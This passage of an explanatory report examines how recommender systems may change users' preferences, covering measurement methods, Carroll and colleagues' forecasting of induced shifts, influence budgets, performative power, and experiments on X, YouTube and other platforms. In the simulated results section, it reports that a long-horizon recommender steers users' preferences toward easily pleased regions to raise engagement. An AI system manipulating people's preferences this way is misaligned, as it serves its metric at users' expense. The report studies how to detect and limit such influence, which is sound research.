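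If the data included a good survey of tastes, performative prediction could give the recommender's total effect on preference without any equations for the loop. Average taste would be 1.316 in a population under the stable recommender and 1 in a similar population whose feed had no cooking videos, so the total effect would be 0.316. Splitting that total into 1.053 units of exposure and an effect of 0.3 per unit requires a causal model with exposure as a separate variable.

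## Measuring preferences as distinct from behaviour

Clicks alone cannot show how far exposure changes taste, so a researcher needs a measure that changes when taste does but not when only the feed does. No available measure fully meets this requirement. Each fails differently, but most of the failures produce signs that a study can look for.

### What counts as a preference shift

A *preference shift* is a lasting change in what a person would choose from the same options, with the same information and in a similar state of mind. Four other changes can produce the same clicks:

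| What changed | Example | How to tell it from a preference shift |
|---|---|---|
| The menu | The feed offers more cooking videos, so the person watches more of them | Offer the same fixed set of videos before and after |
| Information | Someone who always wanted quick dinners learns that a curry takes twenty minutes | Give everyone the relevant facts before measuring |
| Mood | A hungry person lingers on a pasta video | Measure again on other days and at other times |
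| Habit | Someone opens the cooking tab every evening because it comes first | Move the tab and see whether the behaviour survives |

Information is the hardest of the four to separate from preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model a person's beliefs and preferences as separate quantities, both of which an AI system can change. In earlier research, they found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, which shifted once students had better information. A study that ignored beliefs would have recorded this shift as a change in what the students valued.

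Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A feed might strengthen someone's craving for short videos while their wish to read more books stays the same. Clicks mostly reflect the first layer, so a researcher interested in the others needs a different measure.

A change in a person's preferences over time may not be caused by the system. Someone who gets a new kitchen, for example, may come to like cooking regardless of what their feed shows. The system's effect is the difference between the person's current preferences and those they would have had under some alternative, which the researcher has to specify.

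### Surveys and ratings

Researchers can use surveys to ask about any layer of preference, and the experiment on X used them to measure political attitudes. But people often work out an answer on the spot, so their answers depend on the wording, the order of the questions and whatever comes to mind. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention, since someone asked how much they like cooking may settle a question they had never considered.

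The feed affects what comes to mind, so a person who watched ten recipes over breakfast may report more interest in cooking that morning than a week later. The feed can also change the standard people use to rate their own interest. A keen home cook who sees professional chefs every day might start to describe their interest as moderate, even if it has grown.

Researchers can check for several problems with using surveys to measure preferences. They can give the first survey to a random half of the participants, then compare both groups' later answers to see whether taking it changed them. Repeating the survey after participants spend a week away from the app shows how much of the change in their answers depends on recent exposure, although a real shift in taste may also fade. Asking people to choose between a cooking class and a concert ticket avoids the need for a rating scale.

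A platform can bias ratings of individual items by displaying its own prediction first. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after viewing. People's ratings shifted toward the displayed predictions, an effect known as *anchoring*.

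Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system displays a prediction of 4 and the rating moves a fifth of the way toward it, to 3.2. The system's error appears to be 0.8 stars when it is really 1, so this anchoring makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. If the platform raises its predictions for cooking programmes, ratings of those programmes will rise, and an analyst could mistake this for a growing taste for them.

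An immediate rating can't show whether the viewer enjoyed the programme more or just reported a higher number. A study could display randomly altered predictions to measure how much they shift ratings, then ask for a second rating weeks later with no prediction shown. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether other ways of displaying ratings would reduce this bias.

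### Menus, follows and profiles

A *standard menu* is a fixed set of options that the recommender did not pick. If a researcher offers people the same twenty videos in January and in June, a change in their choices cannot come from a change in the menu. Choices from a standard menu are therefore the most direct measure of the disposition to choose.

The recommender can still distort this measure of preference, since a person may pick a video because they recognise the presenter from their feed. The menu should therefore include cooking videos by presenters whom the platform has never shown to that person. If the person's choices shift only towards familiar presenters, they have probably learned some names from the feed without any change in how much they like cooking. The videos also age, so it helps to prepare two equivalent menus and randomise which one comes first.

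The accounts a person follows reflect deliberate choices and usually stay in place for months. But people can only follow accounts they have come across, and the platform influences which ones those are. Many people also never unfollow accounts, so the number of cooking accounts they follow can rise with exposure and fail to fall when their interest fades. Researchers can look for the platform's influence by separating accounts that people found by searching from those that the platform suggested. If all the growth is in suggested accounts, it may reflect only the suggestions.

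The platform's own profile of a user is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the hardest to interpret. For example, the short-video feed estimates a user's embedding from responses to videos that the system chose. The embedding changes when the user's taste changes, but also when the system corrects an early mistake or the company retrains the model. Artificial accounts with fixed viewing rules can reveal part of the problem, because any drift in their profiles must come from the system.

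Some models of profile drift rule out influence by assumption. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a recommender that infers changes in taste from changes in behaviour and attributes them to outside events, such as a pregnancy. They acknowledge that past interactions can also affect preference, but leave that arrow out because the effect is hard to infer and, in their view, relatively weak. They also report that the simpler model performs better. That is a good reason to use it for recommending products but weak evidence about influence, because a model with no influence can fit the data from a settled loop perfectly.

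*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) shows how much users' stated interests can differ from what they click on, using six months of logs from a mobile news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests, but the figure was still 62% when Park randomly swapped the lists of interests between users. Park then compared each user's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories. On average, only 23% of the categories that appeared on at least one of the two lists appeared on both.

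The app let users revise their profiles by hand but stored only the latest version, so nobody could use the profiles to study how users' interests had changed. A platform that wants to measure preference shifts has to save dated copies of each profile.

### Users who manage the recommender

All measures based on behaviour assume that people choose what they like, but some people choose with the algorithm in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this with a purpose-built music player, varying what participants knew about the recommender and how much their actions affected what came later. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to recommenders in everyday life. Some ignore content they like to avoid being flooded with it.

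A cooking enthusiast who skips every second recipe for this reason appears only mildly interested in cooking. The bias can also change over time. If the feed becomes more responsive, the enthusiast may skip more recipes, and their interest in cooking will appear to fall in the log even though it hasn't changed.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less to protect their opinions. Opinions run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended content. Without clicks, the opinion drifts back toward the original. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a person who starts at −1 and always clicks on content at 1 ends up at −0.14. A person who cuts down on clicking whenever their opinion has moved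 by more than 0.2 eventually stays between −1 and −0.8.

Judging by the log, the second person seems to be losing interest in the content, but in the model they click less because the content was changing their mind. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extends the analysis to people who also influence one another, so the recommender can reach someone through friends who still click. Both papers rely on theory and simulation, so they do not show how common such users are.

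One way to detect strategic behaviour is to tell a random group of users that their choices in a session will not affect later recommendations. If they choose differently from everyone else, users ordinarily click partly to influence what the algorithm recommends. Users shown a standard menu should be told the same thing, especially if the menu appears inside the app.

### Estimating hidden preferences from logs

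Surveys and menus only work for recommenders that people have already used. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to use existing logs to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences.

They treat preference as a hidden state that can change at every step. The log contains the items on offer and the item the user chose. To connect the two, they assume a *choice model*, a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to choose each item:

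probability of choosing an item ∝ its share of the feed × exp(β × how much the person likes it)

The number β says how consistently people choose what they like. If β is 0, they pick at random from whatever is on offer.

The choice model can separate a change in what the feed offers from a change in what a person prefers. Suppose β is 1 and a person likes cooking videos one unit more than everything else. If cooking videos make up 20% of the feed, the model predicts that they will make up 40% of the person's choices. If their share of the feed rises to 50%, the predicted figure rises to 73% with no change in taste. If the log instead shows 82% at that share, the model implies that the person's liking has risen from 1 to 1.5.

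Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on the logs. The network uses a person's history to estimate a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people chose, so the training data doesn't need to include their preferences.

The method forecasts the effect of a new recommender by generating a feed from it, simulating the user's choice, adding both to the history and repeating. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of preferences. The method does the same for a recommender that shows items at random, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

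The last step compares the two paths by valuing the items that people chose under the new recommender twice, once by the preferences they had at the time and once by the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. If a person came to value a cooking video at 0.9 but would otherwise have valued it at 0.2, that choice adds 0.7 to the distance.

### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because testing it requires knowing users' true preferences. Each preference is a direction on a circle. The users start with preferences around 130° and gradually adopt ones that suit what they expect the feed to offer. Users near 80° or 270° choose more consistently than others, especially those near 270°. Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender gains from shifting users' preferences towards those two angles.

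A *short-sighted* recommender maximised engagement at the current step. A *long-horizon* recommender used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. A third recommender planned ahead in the same way, but its objective also included how much users would value their choices under their initial and natural preferences.

| How users would value the items they chose | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
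|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its total score was 35% worse. It gathered users in one small region of the circle, far from where they started. Users ended up choosing content that, on balance, they would have disliked under their natural preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly, so a system does not have to plan ahead to shift preferences.

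The third recommender's high total is less impressive given that it learned to maximise that total. It also got 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon recommender, a difference that would matter to a company. The 35% figure also depends on the design of the simulation. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a world in which recommenders do better by shifting people's preferences, and they point out that this won't be true of all real settings.

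The "distance" behind these scores can be negative. For the third recommender, engagement minus the value by initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so users' choices suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. The distance reflects whether users would have liked their choices under their initial preferences, and only indirectly how far their preferences moved.

The table uses the users' true preferences, but a real platform would have only the network's estimates. For the long-horizon recommender, the true distance from natural preferences was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, but the estimates imply only 3.53. For the penalised recommender, the true distance was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. The method still ranked the two correctly, but it worryingly underestimated the larger shift by more than half. A platform could use it to choose between recommenders, but should be wary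 of using it to conclude that one is safe.

### Testing the choice model

The method can only be as good as its choice model, and choices do not fully determine that model. Suppose half the videos in a feed are always about cooking, and the share of cooking videos among those a person chooses rises from 73% to 88%. With β fixed at 1, the formula implies that their liking for cooking has doubled from 1 to 2. But the same percentages would result if their liking stayed at 1 while β rose from 1 to 2, perhaps because better thumbnails made it easier to see what each video was about.

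Carroll and colleagues tested a wrong choice model, in which β varied across the circle in the wrong way. The estimates stayed close to the best achievable ones, though larger errors in the model made them worse. The wrong model also predicted held-out choices less well, and they suggest treating poor prediction as a sign that the choice model is wrong. This check would not work in the thumbnail example, because both explanations predict the same choices. Carroll and colleagues recognise that several sets of preferences may fit the same choices. In their simulation, the assumed mathematical form of the preferences was enough to pick out good estimates, but real users may not have preferences of that form.

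Strategic users violate the choice model in another way, because they sometimes reject what they like most. Carroll and colleagues also define a preference as whatever explains a person's choice at one moment. They say this does not capture long-term preferences, so a passing mood or a habit could count as a shift in preferences.

A small study in which users choose from a fixed menu of videos would help with several of these problems. If the network's estimate of a group's liking for cooking has risen by half a unit, the group should choose more cooking videos from that menu, and should still do so a month later.

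### Testing the baseline

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare people's preferences under a recommender with the preferences they would have if they could see all content and decide for themselves how their tastes develop. No data exist for that situation, so the baseline is instead a recommender that picks content at random, which at least does not select it strategically.

A random feed still influences people, because it shows them whatever creators upload. If half of all uploads were about gambling, the "natural" shift might be toward gambling. In the simulation, the random recommender moved users from around 130° toward 80°, so users shifted substantially even under the baseline.

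The size of a shift therefore depends on what the recommender is compared with. In the running example, a cooking enthusiast with u = 1 and v = 0 has a taste of 1.316 under the recommender and 1 under a feed that ignores taste, a difference of 0.316. The difference is only 0.18 if the comparison is with a recommender that responds half as strongly.

The baseline also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. If a recommender introduces someone to opera and they grow to love it, the change counts against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution, and suggest looking more closely when the distance is large.

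Natural shifts would also be harder to estimate on real platforms, which rarely show random feeds. Half of the simulated training data came from a recommender that showed the random feed 80% of the time, so the network had plenty of evidence about the baseline. Estimating natural shifts from ordinary logs would require extrapolating much further.

Work since 2022 has clarified the theory more than the measurement. Kanwal and Tran recount that Carroll and co-authors later developed *dynamic-reward Markov decision processes*, a mathematical framework in which a system's actions can change the preferences later used to evaluate it. Under this framework, existing training methods prioritise different points in time. For example, training on people's ratings favours their views after an interaction, while recommenders favour immediate engagement.

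That work also proposed a strict standard, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this standard, and often few other actions would. Kanwal and Tran still list learning how preferences evolve and measuring a system's influence on them as tasks for future research.

### Influence budgets

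Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence directly with an *influence budget*. They compare a person's expected preferences under a system with those under a chosen baseline. The difference at each step must stay below a cap, and the sum of the differences over the whole period must stay below a budget, B. The baseline can vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, since pupils are supposed to change.

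Carroll and colleagues add their penalty for shifts to the engagement objective, so enough engagement can offset a large shift. A budget rules out any shift above a set limit, regardless of engagement.

Because the budget adds up differences over time, a difference uses more of it the longer it lasts. With weekly steps, a difference of 0.316 that persists for a year adds up to 16.4. With B = 10, the recommender would exceed its budget in the 32nd week, even if the person's taste had stopped changing long before.

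Kanwal and Tran's formula limits the size of the difference from the baseline at each moment, although they describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.3, the formula would allow a jump of 0.29 in one week but not a rise to 0.31 over ten years. To limit speed, it would need to compare each week's difference with the previous week's.

The calculation also has to follow individuals, because a budget based on the average user would miss personalisation that pushes enthusiasts and sceptics apart.

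Kanwal and Tran don't propose values for the cap or the budget, and no one can enforce the budget without some measure of preference. They suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed decision context when preferences are hidden. This amounts to offering the same standard menu to one group under the system and another under the baseline.

### Performative power

Another line of research measures how far a platform can steer what people do, without asking what they prefer. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in people's data:

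performative power = maximum over the firm's possible actions of the average over people of the expected distance between their data now and their data after the action

The data could be the minutes that each viewer spends on cooking videos in a week. Suppose the platform could change its feed so that half of its viewers watched 30 minutes more and the other half 30 minutes less. Average viewing would stay the same, but performative power would be at least 30 minutes, because the definition counts the size of each person's change regardless of direction. Any single action gives a lower bound, since the platform might have another action with a larger effect.

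Hardt and colleagues intend the measure for competition policy. They prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering and can do almost as well by fitting the data it already has. In their market model, personalisation increases a firm's performative power, while two firms with interchangeable services may have none.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how many clicks a search engine has the power to redirect by rearranging a page. They started from a 2017 European Commission decision that fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

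They built Powermeter, a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, Powermeter hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. A repeated search kept its arrangement, so reloading the page could not move a participant into a different experimental group. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

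Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, 98.9% of them on Google. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points. On searches that normally bring up a shopping box, combining a one-place drop with advertisements and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66%. The effect of a one-place drop looked even larger on Bing, but that estimate is much less certain because it is based on only about 500 clicks.

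The participants were people the researchers knew or had emailed, so they may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom.

These are large effects on behaviour, but they don't show whether anyone's preferences changed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the order of results would make no difference if stable preferences alone determined clicks. But clicks can also depend on what people see first, even when preferences are stable. A choice model like the one above, with β = 1 and no allowance for position, would represent the fall from 43% to 24% as a drop of 0.87 units in how much people liked the result.

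The experiment also could not have detected a lasting shift in preference. Its analysis assumes that the arrangement of results in one search does not affect behaviour in later searches, and such a shift would violate that assumption.

Under the same definition, performative power could also measure how far a platform can move people's tastes, if each person's data were their choices from a standard menu. An experiment would then have to assign each person to one arrangement for weeks or months, instead of drawing a new one for every search.

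## What experiments on recommender systems have found

An experiment can detect a lasting change in what people value only if it keeps each person on one version of a feed for weeks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this on the social network X in the summer of 2023, as reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which ranks posts and adds some from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

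Before the study, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed and one that switched it off for people who had used the algorithmic feed. Both test influence, the arrow from exposure to preference, with political opinions as the preference instead of a taste for cooking.

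### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 in the same direction, well within what chance could produce. Neither switch detectably changed people's party identification or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

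The raw answers show the pattern. The first column of figures gives average scores out of 100, and the others give percentages of participants.

| Feed before the study, then during it | Republican policy priorities | Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | No positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Chronological, algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
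| Algorithmic, chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |
| Algorithmic, algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |

Three of the groups look much alike. The one that stands apart used the chronological feed both before and during the study.

The missing effect comes from the larger group, so a small sample is unlikely to explain it. The P value for switching off implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, and a full reversal of −0.12 lies far outside it. Co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost (2026) that the researchers had expected some effect on attitudes but had not expected it to be so one-directional.

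A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. The corresponding shares were 27.3% and 21.5% for posts by political activists, and 11.3% and 26.7% for posts by news organisations.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, and especially more conservative activists. Participants who switched it off kept following the same accounts, whose posts fill a chronological feed. The researchers calculated that if those who had switched the algorithm on had gone back to chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the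 feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout.

If this is right, the asymmetry in opinions comes from an asymmetry in exposure. Among the 599 participants who recorded their feeds at the end, switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative content by 0.35 standard deviations, while switching it off barely changed that share. The opinions might still be fully reversible, because switching the algorithm off did not reverse the exposure.

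A model with one equilibrium for each feed setting would then be wrong. Two people with the same setting and outside influences could settle at different opinions because one had once used the algorithm, which is a form of path dependence. The modeller could fix the model by adding the list of followed accounts as a variable, with an equation that makes the list grow more easily than it shrinks.

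Followed accounts may not explain the whole effect. For them to sustain a shift of 0.12 on their own, a change of one standard deviation in following would have to shift opinion by about 0.7 standard deviations, which seems a lot. The people who started on the chronological feed are also a puzzle. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so many of them had presumably used it before opting out. If it has a lasting effect, they should already have been affected, unless their earlier use was brief or the algorithm had changed since.

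Alternatively, the effect may fade too slowly to see in seven weeks. A model with one equilibrium per feed could then still be correct, because the study would have ended before the loop settled. But slowness alone does not produce an asymmetry. In the differential equations for the cooking feed, taste moves toward its new level at the same speed in both directions, so seven weeks without the algorithm should undo at least as much as seven weeks with it had added. To explain the asymmetry, opinions would have to form quickly and fade slowly. If long-term users of the algorithm carried a shift of 0.12, the interval above implies that losing half of it would take about 20 weeks or more. That is possible for settled opinions but harder to believe for views on the Trump investigations, which were still unfolding that summer, so people who had switched the algorithm off were partly forming their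 views under the new feed.

The two starting groups may also contain different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. They may be easier to influence, or react more strongly to a feed they had deliberately avoided. If so, each person could have one equilibrium per feed, but with their own value of *a*, and the result for one group would not carry over to the other. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's demographics and found the same asymmetry, but they acknowledge that reweighting cannot rule out differences in unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control.

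Of these explanations, the evidence on exposure best supports followed accounts, though it comes from a small subsample. A study could separate the explanations by turning the recommender on for a group of people, then turning it off again for a randomly chosen half of them. If opinions stayed the same only among people who kept their new accounts, the accounts would be responsible.

### Other ways of removing the algorithm

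During the 2020 US election, Guess and co-authors (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content that people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, although many readers took it as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching it on did.

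Experiments that take people off a platform have had somewhat different results. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm, so these results fit the explanation based on followed accounts. But it also frees up time for television, friends and other news, any of which could change someone's politics.

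### Reranking hostile posts

The switch to X's algorithm also reduced posts from liberal news outlets by 0.43 standard deviations, so it could have changed opinions by more than one route. Treating the switch as an instrument and dividing 0.12 by 0.35 may therefore not give the effect of conservative content alone. A cleaner test changes only one kind of content.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed participants' X feeds without the platform's help. Their browser extension intercepted each feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of hostility, such as partisan animosity and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and in another it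 inserted more of them. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to the feed in the first three days, and 1,256 people completed it.

Participants rated their warmth toward supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.11 points (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The changes were also about two points in each direction in the version that *Science* published in 2025, according to Northeastern University.

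The extension reapplied its rule whenever the feed loaded, so X could not restore the hostile posts by adapting to the user. The experiment that removed these posts is therefore close to an open-loop test, with exposure held near zero. The other experiment added hostile posts while X continued to choose the rest of the feed.

The sizes of the two effects are a little odd. The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by 23%, so if the effect were proportional to exposure, the cut should have mattered about four times as much. Perhaps the first few hostile posts account for most of the effect, or perhaps the inserted posts, which came from other participants' feeds, affected people unusually strongly. The intervals are wide enough that chance could also explain the mismatch.

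The experiment also does not show a lasting change. Participants answered the final survey the day after the study ended, so some of the effect may have reflected their mood or what was still on their minds. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the final one. The change in warmth would count as a preference shift only if it lasted through a few weeks of ordinary use.

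The result shows that affective polarisation can change within a week, although seven weeks of using X's own algorithm did not detectably change it. The most likely reason for the difference is that switching between feeds changes exposure to hostile posts much less than removing them does.

### Short sessions on an imitation YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos on gun control and the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A *balanced* system offered two videos from each side. A *slanted* system offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did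 not. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and immediately after it.

This experiment compares a feed that responds to the viewer with one that does not, which in the running example means changing *b*. Such a change can move people's views further apart without changing the average view, so Liu and colleagues sensibly analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

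The slanted system changed what people watched. It raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Most effects on attitudes, measured on an index from 0 to 1, were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved to the right by 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video did so by 0.05.

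The experiments were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index. However, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is only a quarter to a half of one video, so the experiments could have detected an effect on attitudes only if one extra video from a given side moved the index by roughly 0.04 to 0.17. The null result is therefore good evidence that a modest slant does little in one sitting, but weaker evidence about the effect of the videos themselves. The choice of starting video affected moderates' viewing much more and did have some effect on their attitudes.

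The fourth experiment tested the *rabbit hole* hypothesis, that recommendations draw people in by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants had no choice of videos and watched a sequence about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Liu and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of sequence in their effect on attitudes, though moderates again responded to which side the videos took. The researchers also checked YouTube's actual recommendations and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

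Haroon and co-authors ran a longer experiment on YouTube itself, with more than 2,000 frequent users. According to Liu and colleagues, nudges led people to watch more balanced news, again with no detectable effect on attitudes.

### Bots in place of viewers

Researchers can use automated accounts to measure the other arrow of the loop, from behaviour to exposure. In a 2024 study of YouTube, Hosseinmardi and co-authors used *counterfactual bots*, which first copied a real person's viewing history and then followed the site's recommendations by a fixed rule, while the person had gone on choosing freely. The bots ended up watching less partisan content than the people they had copied. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes a co-author, Manoel Ribeiro, as concluding that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content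 than they do now.

In a second test, bots with a history of partisan viewing switched to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations became moderate after about 30 videos, and homepage recommendations took longer, according to *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News). YouTube's side of the loop can therefore adjust within days for a regular viewer. If the whole loop takes months to settle, the delay probably comes from the user.

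These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes viewers toward more partisan videos than they would choose themselves, but they do not show where viewers' tastes came from. Suppose recommendations in 2019 gave someone a taste for partisan videos, and they have sought them out ever since. A bot that copied this person's history in 2022 and then followed milder recommendations would watch less partisan content than the person did, and anyone comparing the two would attribute the difference to the person's own preferences.

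Other audits have measured the political lean of recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots with viewing histories from far left to far right. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a Republican skew in its bots' feeds and compared it with the skew that the videos' popularity alone would produce. Along with the conservative tilt on X, these findings suggest that the direction of the lean depends on the platform and the period. Many older audits did not measure the feedback loop. *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, notes that most studies did not consider personalisation, so they measured what the site recommends after a given video and not how it adapts to a given person.

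### Films, celebrities and games

Political opinions may be unusually hard to change, since people hear about politics from many sources. Experiments on entertainment could better show how feeds affect ordinary tastes, but most record only what people watch.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) also asked people what they expected to like. They used MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of 250. The site could recommend films from the first group. It showed films from the second group only in surveys, where users saw the title and poster and guessed how they would rate the film. It did not recommend films from the third group or include them in surveys.

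Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group. Appearing in a survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by 1.8, so reminding people that a film exists explains little of the effect of recommendation. When users were unsure about a film, recommending it also made them more certain and moved their expected rating toward the site's prediction. It also made them much more likely to open the film's page and read about it.

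The comparison may understate the effect of exposure, because a recommended film could sit at the top of the homepage on many visits, while a surveyed film appeared only briefly. Even so, the changes in belief show that recommendations work partly by informing people. Someone who watches a Korean thriller because the site predicts 4.5 stars may already have wanted that kind of film.

Information alone can also create a feedback loop. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film makes people more certain about similar films, and that people are more likely to watch films they feel certain about. A recommender could therefore narrow someone's viewing to thrillers without making them like thrillers more. A researcher with only the viewing log would probably mistake this for a change in taste.

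Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users for eight weeks after the Chinese bedtime campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal, but use between 1 and 5 a.m. was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues also tried to check whether the clips had made people fonder of celebrities, as advertisements might. If so, people should have become more likely to watch the videos they were shown, especially in categories popular with celebrity fans. Viewing rates rose in almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. The mix of videos in the feed, however, shifted toward the categories that celebrity fans watch. These results are evidence against people having developed a new taste for celebrities, and they support the view that the system had learned to choose videos better.

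This does not rule out a more general influence, such as a habit of staying up late with the app. Luo and colleagues point out that people did not watch more live streams, as they should have if they had become more attached to the platform. But a habit of swiping through short videos need not extend to live streams. Their account also fits poorly with the figures for celebrity videos, whose share of the feed rose by 1.5% during the campaign but was only 0.6% higher over the next eight weeks, while the share of gaming videos stayed 3.9% higher. If the system had discovered an unmet demand for celebrities, we would expect it to keep meeting that demand.

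Netflix has run experiments that would suit the study of influence. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes one that lasted five weeks, with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of others. This adds a push on exposure, like the bonus for cooking videos. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses a *holdback test*, which withholds recent improvements to the recommender from a small fraction of members. This compares a more responsive system with a less responsive one. Both studies analyse what people watch. If Netflix also offered these groups a standard menu a few months later, it could learn whether five weeks of unscripted shows leave people with a stronger taste for them.

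### Simulations

A simulation can cover years of interaction between users and a recommender in a few minutes, and the simulated users' tastes often narrow or drift apart. But the modeller has to specify how exposure changes taste, so the influence in the results comes from that assumption. A simulation of the cooking feed will show influence if the modeller sets *a* above zero and none if *a* is zero, whatever real people are like.

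Simulations are still useful for working out the effects an assumed influence would have, and for checking, as Carroll and colleagues did, whether a method can recover a known influence. They can also show that a pattern doesn't require influence. Liu and colleagues cite work by Chaney and co-authors (2018) on how training a recommender on data shaped by its own earlier recommendations can make users' behaviour more alike. A researcher who sees users' viewing converge on a real platform should therefore not assume that their tastes have converged.

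### How far the null results reach

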